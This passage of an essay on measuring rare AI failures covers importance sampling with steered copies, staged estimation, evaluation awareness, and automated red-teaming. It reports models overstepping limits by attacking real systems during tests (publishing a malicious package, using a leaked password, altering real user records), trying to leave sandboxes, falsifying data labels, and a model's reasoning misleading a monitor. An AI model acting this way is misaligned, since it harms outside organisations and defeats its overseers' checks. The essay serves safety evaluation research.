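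The team forecast the aggregate risk by drawing many random probabilities, taking the ordinary ones from the test and the extreme ones from the fitted line. When they used 1,000 queries to forecast the risk for up to 500,000, the forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with more than 300 for the log-normal. That is accurate enough to distinguish a negligible risk from a serious one, but not for a developer to promise a particular failure rate.

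For most of these results, the team measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence by multiplying the model's probabilities for each of its tokens, which requires no sampling. But a model can give the same information in many other sentences, so the true probability of a harmful answer is higher.

In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team sampled at least 100 answers to each query and counted those that contained a key term. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether any query would exceed a 50% elicitation probability. This test is closer to what a developer wants to know, but sampling 100 answers to each of 1,000 queries means generating 100,000 answers. Even then, 100 answers per query are too few to measure a probability much below 1%.

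### Sampling from a less safe copy

Importance sampling reduces the number of answers needed for each query. Testers sample from an altered copy of the model that fails more often, then give each answer a weight to correct for the alteration:

estimated probability = average of (probability under the original ÷ probability under the copy) × (1 if harmful, 0 if not)

The average includes all the copy's answers. Suppose the original gives harmful answers 0.01% of the time and the copy gives them 50% of the time, with each harmful answer 5,000 times as likely to come from the copy as from the original. Every harmful answer then has a weight of 1/5,000. Among 1,000 answers from the copy, about 500 would be harmful, and the estimate would be 500 × (1/5,000) ÷ 1,000 = 0.01%, which matches the original's rate. Its standard error would be about 3% of the estimate. Sampling the original directly would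 take about 10 million answers for the same precision.

Real copies are less perfect. Angell and colleagues make theirs with activation steering, which changes the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They run the model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and subtract the average internal activity for one set from the average for the other. The difference is a direction associated with refusing, and partly removing it makes the model refuse less.

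Too little steering produces few harmful answers, while too much makes the weights vary greatly because it produces answers that the original would hardly ever give. To keep the copy close to the original, the team can blend the two models' probabilities for each token, and it can let the copy write only the first few tokens before the original takes over. After the switch, the original's own probabilities determine each token, so the rest of the answer does not change the weight. The team picks the strength of each adjustment using a tenth of the requests.

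With 1,000 answers per request from the copy, the estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 answers by the original. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. It also worked for flattery and invented facts in answers to harmless but leading questions, and it helped most where the behaviour was rarest. But the comparison cannot check estimates much below 1 in 10,000, because 10,000 direct samples usually contain no example of anything much rarer. Some of the published estimates are below one in a billion, and the experiment does not confirm them.

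Because these estimates took less computation, the team could test how much wording matters. Another model reworded 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, keeping the meaning. For one hateful request, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% with the worst rewording. Direct sampling confirmed the general pattern. In a subset of 100 requests, with 100 samples per prompt, 11% of the originals and 61% of the worst rewordings drew at least one harmful answer. A developer who precisely measured only one phrasing of each dangerous request could therefore still badly misjudge how likely the model is to give harmful answers on that topic.

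Angell and colleagues also used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, with good results. This was a fairly easy test, because the larger set was little more than twice the size of the smaller one and a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both.

### When the copy misses some failures

Importance sampling is correct on average as long as the copy can produce every harmful answer that the original can. Blending the original's probabilities into the copy's guarantees this, but a limited number of samples can still give a poor estimate. In an invented example, the original gives two types of harmful answers, and the copy makes only one of them common.

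| | Share of the original's answers | Share of the copy's answers | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, type A | 0.002% | 50% | 0.00004 |
| Harmful answers, type B | 0.008% | 0.001% | 8 |

The true failure rate is 0.01%. In 99% of tests with 1,000 answers from the copy, no answer of type B appears and the estimate is about 0.002%, a fifth of the true rate. In nearly all the others, one such answer appears and its large weight raises the estimate to about 0.8%, 80 times the true rate. These errors cancel out over many repetitions, but a developer who runs the test once will almost certainly get a falsely reassuring estimate.

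Statisticians usually check how evenly the weights are spread, because a few enormous weights indicate an unreliable estimate. That check would not help here, because in 99% of these tests every harmful answer has the same weight, which gives a perfect result. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* explains that no check on the observed weights can rule out failures that the copy has not produced. A copy made by suppressing refusals could similarly miss failures, because it might seldom produce answers that start with a refusal and then help anyway, even if the original sometimes does.

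### Newer methods

Angell and colleagues need examples of failures to build and adjust their copy, which is a problem when failures are almost impossible to find. *Iterative Unalignment* (September 2026) avoids this by retraining the copy with a substitute goal. If the failure is that an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes important data, the substitute goal could be to issue a delete command more often. The copy will sometimes issue the command without having the permissions, but those answers count as zero, so they waste samples and do no other harm.

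A penalty during training limits how far the copy moves from the original, and the program adjusts the penalty's strength based on how uneven the weights are. The penalty can't recover a type of failure that the substitute goal ignores.

The researchers tested this on 319 events, such as a particular word appearing in the next 10 to 50 tokens. They chose such events because they could calculate the true probability from the model's own probabilities, even when it was one in a billion. For GPT-2 Small and events rarer than 1 in 10 million, 128 samples usually gave an estimate within a factor of about 15 of the true probability. Training each copy took another 38,400 samples, but for events between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100 million, the whole procedure still needed less than 1/800 of the computing that direct sampling would.

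The method saved less computation when an event could happen in more ways. For three given words in any order, it reduced computation by at most a factor of 11, and for the more common combinations it needed more computation than direct sampling. Dangerous behaviour can usually happen in many ways, so the factor of 800 is probably a poor guide to how much computation a safety team would save.

Other researchers avoid the altered copy by estimating a rare event's probability in stages. If 10% of cases reach the first level of severity, 10% of those reach the second, and so on, then one case in a million reaches the sixth level, although no single stage is rare. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply this method to a network's internal activity. They estimate how often a random input makes a given token the model's top choice in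 networks of one, two and four layers, for events with probabilities from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion.

Older importance sampling methods often returned an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest of these events. Another existing method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. The staged method was less biased, though its errors varied more from one token to another. Parulekar and Liu found that the staged method did about as well or better when the scoring rule penalized overestimates and underestimates equally, but the overestimating method did better when the rule penalized underestimates much more heavily. They suggest that someone auditing for catastrophes may reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate. One weakness of their staged method is that it can reach patterns of internal activity that no actual text would produce.

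Eshra and colleagues applied the staged approach in September 2026 without access to a model's internals. Their program starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 with the most severe responses. It then generates 900 similar prompts whose responses are at least as severe as the mildest of those 100, and repeats the process. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, the successive cutoffs were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and the target was 20,000. Each cutoff kept a tenth of the prompts, and about 33.5% of the final set reached the target. Using 3,700 prompts in total, they therefore estimate the probability of reaching the target as 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 0.03%.

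That probability applies only to the random prompts the program generates, which are strings of tokens rather than ordinary questions. Nemotron Nano 9B produced an overlong response 54.5% of the time with one source of prompts and 0.9% of the time with another. Eshra and colleagues warn against reading such figures as failure rates in real use. Staging also needs a measure of partial progress toward the failure. Response length works as such a measure, but an agent that has not yet deleted a database may show no sign of being partway to doing so.

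*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) also uses a score to guide its sampling. It repeatedly alters an answer, favouring changes that raise the score. *Iterative Unalignment* tested this method with slightly more compute than its own, and the method found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

| Method | Behaviour measured | Models tested | Lowest probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
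| Angell and colleagues | Harmful answers, flattery, invented facts | Five small open models | Checked to about 1 in 10,000 |
| Parulekar and Liu | One token as the top choice | Networks with one to four layers | About 1 in a billion |
| *Iterative Unalignment* | Chosen words, profanity | GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2 | About 1 in a billion |
| Eshra and colleagues | Overlong or repetitive answers | Ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | About 1 in 4,000 |

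The methods that estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion do so for harmless events in small models, where researchers can check the answer. The only method in the table that its developers tried on frontier models measured wasted computing, and the events involved were far more common. None of these researchers has measured a dangerous behaviour of a frontier model at a probability of one in a billion, and it is hard to see how they would check such a figure.

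### What the estimates assume

Forecasts and staged estimates both describe a particular source of inputs. Jones and colleagues assume that real queries will resemble the test queries except in number, but they point out that attackers adapt and ordinary users find new uses for a model. A change in the environment can matter as much as a change in the queries, as OpenAI's low forecast for calculator hacking showed. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast with real queries after release, which would help with gradual changes.

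The forecasts also assume that danger increases smoothly from ordinary inputs to extreme ones. Suppose a model behaves perfectly unless a message contains one rare phrase, which always makes it fail. If the phrase appears in 1 message in 50,000, a test of 1,000 messages has a 98% chance of missing it, in which case the ten highest scores would give no sign of it. Even without such jumps, Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations of at most three orders of magnitude. Extrapolating from thousands of queries to billions goes far beyond that range and requires much more trust in the method.

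Steering or retraining a copy requires the model's weights, so outsiders cannot do it with a closed model unless the developer lets them. Long tasks are a problem even for the developer, because the weight given to an answer is a product with one factor for each token. If every factor were 1.01, the weight would be about 1.1 after 10 tokens and about 21,000 after 1,000. Angell and colleagues tested single replies by models that do not reason at length first, and the word tests in *Iterative Unalignment* stopped at 50 tokens. An agent that works for hours writes far more. The methods also reproduce the grader's mistakes, since they estimate how often the model produces something the grader would flag.

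### Diffuse failures

No breakdown by group can isolate a failure that is spread evenly across inputs, but elicitation probabilities can still measure it because they can be estimated for a single input. If a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing on each input, an accurate estimate for any one input gives the overall rate.

Elicitation probabilities can also help testers tell a diffuse failure from a concentrated one before they see either. The two failures in the earlier example both have an overall rate of 1 in 100,000, but one is confined to 1% of inputs and the other is equally likely on every input. A pass-or-fail test of 1,000 random inputs has a 99% chance of finding no failures in either case. If the testers could calculate the elicitation probabilities exactly, they would find about ten inputs with a probability of 0.001 in the first case and all 1,000 with a probability of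 0.00001 in the second.

In the first case, the testers could read those ten inputs and look for what they have in common. Slice discovery normally needs observed failures, but here it could start from inputs on which the model is merely more likely to fail. In the second case, searching for a group would not help, and the developer would have to make the model safer in general or limit how often people can try.

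## Systems that recognise a test and searches for failures

The fourth condition is that the system behaves the same way in tests as in real use, because otherwise a failure rate measured in tests is a poor guide to real use. Face recognition largely meets this condition. A border gate may take worse photographs than those in NIST's collections, but an algorithm gives the same pair of photographs the same score wherever it runs. A language model's answer depends on everything in its input, including any signs of a test, so it may respond differently to a tester and a user with the same problem.

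### Three measures of evaluation awareness

Besides forecasting misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues compared how GPT-5.2 handled real use, replayed conversations and conventional tests. To measure detection, they gave each finished record to a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether it came from real use or a test. To measure voiced awareness, they used a monitoring model to search GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) was being tested. They used another monitor to detect metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the work.

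| Source of the record | Classified as a test when asked | Voiced awareness | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |

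Scheming tests check whether a model secretly works against its developers, and reward-hacking tests check whether it gets a high score without doing the task as intended.

The detection figures show only that GPT-5.2 can tell these tests from real use when asked. The copy's reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Recognising a competition problem also gives a model little reason to solve it differently. The real conversations that the copy mistook for tests were mostly from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

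Voiced awareness is better evidence about what happened during the task, but it misses any recognition that the model does not write down. The 26.8% average also pools 15 tests but comes mostly from one, on sabotaging safety evaluations, which supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 samples. GPT-5.2 voiced awareness in 43.7% of that test's samples and in none of the samples from eight others. Weighting the 15 tests equally would lower the average to about 4.5%.

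### Replayed conversations and simulated tools

Replayed conversations were close to real ones on all three measures, but in this comparison GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. To forecast how a new model will behave, a developer has to give it conversations that an older model held, and the older model's style might reveal to the new model that they are replays.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of such traces. Li and colleagues gave 12 models 746 records of tests and real use and asked where each record came from. The models' AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89 (0.5 is chance), and the newest model from each of the three closed developers did best. In a separate experiment, all the models tested rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. Which model had written the conversation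 explained about 11% of the variation in the ratings, and this figure hardly fell when the judging model rewrote up to the last nine messages. Li and colleagues therefore recommend using real conversations from the same family of models where possible.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from the company's staff. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original records. Those records came from several models, so Astra's rate may be higher partly because it voices such awareness more often in every setting. It may also have detected flaws in the simulation.

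Another model imitated the responses of tools, as in the company's earlier experiment with coding agents. When a judge was given a real record and a simulated one and had to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, down from 49.5% in the earlier experiment. The judge was also a newer model, so either the simulations had become less convincing or the judge had become better at spotting them. Simulated tools evidently remove most of the obvious clues, but developers have to recheck their realism with each generation of models.

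### Whether awareness changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test, say so, and still behave exactly as it would in real use. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so and acting on it. It cites experiments in which researchers altered a model's internal representation of being in a test, which changed how often it complied with harmful requests. These experiments are stronger evidence that awareness affects behaviour than a high detection score is, because the researchers changed the awareness and observed the result.

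Reports on other models are hard to compare. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) points out that some of their metrics measure what a model represents internally about being tested, while others measure what it says or does about it. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model voiced awareness of being tested much more than earlier models did. Sonnet 5's internal states also largely separated tests from real use, but the effects on its behaviour were modest.

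Williams and colleagues had a monitor rate how much metagaming affected GPT-5.2's decisions, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 50.5 in the scheming tests, 72.7 in the reward-hacking tests and 0.08 in real use. Most of this difference probably reflects how rarely GPT-5.2 reasoned about oversight in real use. The monitor also inferred causes from written reasoning, and a model can write down a reason that didn't affect what it did.

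OpenAI's results for Astra show that a good score is harder to interpret when the model may have recognised the test. In one test, models worked on extremely hard hacking problems, and the testers had planted an easier target in a neighbouring system that the models had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of runs, and Astra did so in none. But this test also produced much more metagaming than the replayed coding tasks. Much of Astra's metagaming was about whether the problem was intentionally impossible, and a model that suspects this might be unusually careful.

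On the replayed coding tasks, OpenAI counted 73 serious misbehaviour flags for Sol and 34 for Astra, a fall of 53%. When it excluded every task in which either model had voiced awareness of being tested, the fall was about 57%. Voiced awareness therefore does not seem to explain the improvement, although unvoiced awareness still could.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, drew a more cautious conclusion from its own tests of Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But across Apollo's tests, Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an outside evaluator that declined to give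 any assessment of a model because the model voiced such awareness so often.

### Real systems taken for a simulation

The usual worry is that a model will behave well in a test and badly in use. Anthropic discovered a different problem in 2026, when some of its models attacked real organisations during tests. In July, it reported finding three such incidents in a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In September, it added a fourth and published a detailed assessment of the models' behaviour.

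All four incidents happened in exercises where a model had to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. According to the instructions, the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked a password, which Mythos 5 used to enter a security company's live database. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, then downloaded and altered its users' records.

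At first Anthropic thought the models had attacked real systems because they mistook those systems for part of the simulation. The September assessment largely withdrew that explanation for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool response from the incident by itself, and the copies judged that 79% of the responses were probably from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly identified evidence of real systems in its reasoning for only 1% of its actions.

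Anthropic then replayed the run with altered evidence, starting from just before Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package. When the evidence included signs of a real system, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. Yet it went outside its permitted area in about 45% of replays either way. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the planned upload, and even then the model searched for a simulated way to do it in 22% of replays.

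Permission affected Opus 4.7's behaviour more than realism did. The model had already recognised that its target was a real company, and adding a genuine-looking business registration hardly changed how often it continued (67% of replays, against 69% without it). A banner saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and in most of those replays the model took only harmless actions, such as reading public pages. A direct note from the operator cut the rate to zero.

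These replays are better evidence than the models' own explanations because Anthropic changed one thing at a time. They are imperfect, since each began partway through a run, after the model had chosen a course. But they make it hard to blame the incidents only on the models' mistaken beliefs about where they were. Anthropic also identified what it called biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and recklessness, meaning that they kept pursuing the task when their actions could cause harm.

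The reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's written claim that everything was simulated. It flagged about 50% when it could not see the reasoning. Anthropic believes the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to carry out a cyberattack and further safeguards apply. It nevertheless raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", as it reported in the September system card for its next models.

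### Test and real use as two groups

An evaluation broken down by topic, language and task length can have hundreds of rows, all of them from tests. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the most important comparison is between tests and real use, but the data includes no real use.

Suppose a model judges 99% of test inputs and 5% of real inputs to be tests, roughly the rates at which GPT-5.2 did so when asked. In one version of this hypothetical, the model fails on 1% of the inputs it judges to be real and on no others. In a second version, it fails at the same rate, but only on inputs it judges to be tests.

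| | Fails only when it takes the input for real use | Fails only when it takes the input for a test |
|---|---|---|
| Measured failure rate in tests | 0.01% | 0.99% |
| Failure rate in real use | 0.95% | 0.05% |

Tests understate the real failure rate by a factor of 95 in the first version and overstate it by a factor of about 20 in the second. Even in the second version, 1 in 2,000 real uses would go wrong because the model mistook them for tests. Mythos 5's training may have encouraged that mistake. Many training tasks use simulated websites and systems, and Anthropic suggests that its models may therefore tend to conclude they are in a simulation when they are unsure.

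Conventional tests are usually harder than ordinary requests and cover different topics, so a difference in failure rates between the two groups could have nothing to do with awareness. Replaying real conversations holds the topic and difficulty roughly constant. Adding or removing clues that a situation is real, as Anthropic did, comes closer to isolating the effect of awareness. Developers can also apply the same grader before and after release, but users will already have encountered any failures found after release. A model could also misbehave too rarely for tests to catch.

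### Searching for failures on purpose

Testers can also try to make a model fail, which is called red-teaming. People are good at inventing situations and noticing behaviour that no metric covers. OpenAI's expert testers, for example, noticed that GPT-4o felt slightly off. But people are slow, and Apollo used six environments in the three days it had to test Astra.

Automated auditing agents do the same work at a much larger scale. In Anthropic's system, which has a public version called Petri, an auditor model starts from a description of a scenario, plays the people and computer systems that the tested model deals with, and adapts as it tries to draw out misbehaviour. Another model grades the result. After the incidents, Anthropic used the system to test models on hacking exercises whose only solution lay outside the permitted area, and on ordinary technical tasks that a model could not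 finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

| Model | Severely harmful action in a hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 was by far the worst in the hacking exercises, which Anthropic ran 150 times. Anthropic also describes it as the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, but Sonnet 4.6 ranks higher in the company's chart. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 have similar results in the first column but quite different results in the second, so a single misbehaviour score for each model would have hidden where the newer model improved.

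### Existence and rate

One run in which a model plants a malicious package is enough to show that the model can do so, provided that the grader has read the run correctly. Even 150 runs do not show how often it will happen in use. That depends on two numbers:

failure rate in use = share of uses in which the triggering conditions arise × failure rate under those conditions

An audit can at best estimate how often a model fails on a given kind of task. The number of failures in real use also depends on how common those tasks are. If tasks like Anthropic's hacking exercise made up 1 in 1,000 uses, a failure rate of 82% would mean 820 failures per million uses, but if they made up one in a million, it would mean less than one. Anthropic doesn't know how common such tasks are, and it warns that 82% is probably too high even for them, because the auditor keeps adjusting the situation to provoke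 the model.

The July review illustrates how far apart such figures can be. Its three incidents involved six runs, about 1 in 23,500 of those reviewed. This is not a rate for ordinary use either, since the runs came from tests of several models and the review could have missed some cases.

Small changes in a scenario can also greatly change the rate. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which the internet appeared to be available by accident. According to the Astra system card, Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and its actions included trying to slip malicious code into open-source software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it went out of bounds in 2 of 500 runs. Both results show that Astra can do this, but neither 12% nor 0.4% is how often it will do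 so for its users.

### The case for worst-case search

The main argument for searching is that some failures are too rare and too harmful to wait for. Replayed conversations are unlikely to contain them, so OpenAI also considers red-teaming necessary. A tester who suspects that impossible tasks cause a failure can write such a task in an afternoon instead of sampling millions of conversations to find one. Attackers search too, so a failure that ordinary users never trigger may still matter if an attacker can trigger it on purpose.

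Critics can object that a determined auditor will find failures that never arise in use, and Anthropic's results partly support them. In the simulated hacking exercises, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were fake. Perhaps they would have stopped if the systems had been real. But Mythos 5 had written the same thing about real systems, so harmful behaviour in a simulation cannot be dismissed just because the model recognised the simulation. AISI left the same question open for Astra and began further experiments on it.

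The evidence is stronger for the other half of the objection, that searches miss failures. In June 2026, Anthropic rated Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's. Its audits had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted area. Astra's system card contains a similar warning. Astra did not attack the target OpenAI planted, but it made dozens of attacks in AISI's exercises, which offered a different opportunity to break the rules.

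A search that finds nothing is more informative if the testers know it could have found something. Anthropic built a simplified copy of the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. None of Anthropic's released models carried out the attack. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit badly designed tasks carried it out in 38% of runs, so the scenario could at least reveal the behaviour in a model prone to it.

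Search is most useful to disaggregated evaluation when it reveals a group that nobody had thought to test, and Anthropic's replays point to several. When the instructions gave one of the models from the incidents a permitted way to abandon an impossible task, it always did so within four turns of losing its target. A reminder of the permitted targets stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Developers can look in real use for impossible tasks that the model has no permitted way to abandon, and for tasks whose limits were stated much earlier. A group limited to hacking exercises would have been too narrow, because models also tried to leave the sandbox during ordinary software work.

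Developers can then count how often each condition occurs and test it separately, with enough runs to measure a failure rate and with variations that the auditor did not select for causing failures. This gives them an estimate they can check instead of a single alarming transcript. It works only for failures that the search has found, and if the model can still recognise the new tests, the estimate will have the same weakness as those from the old tests.
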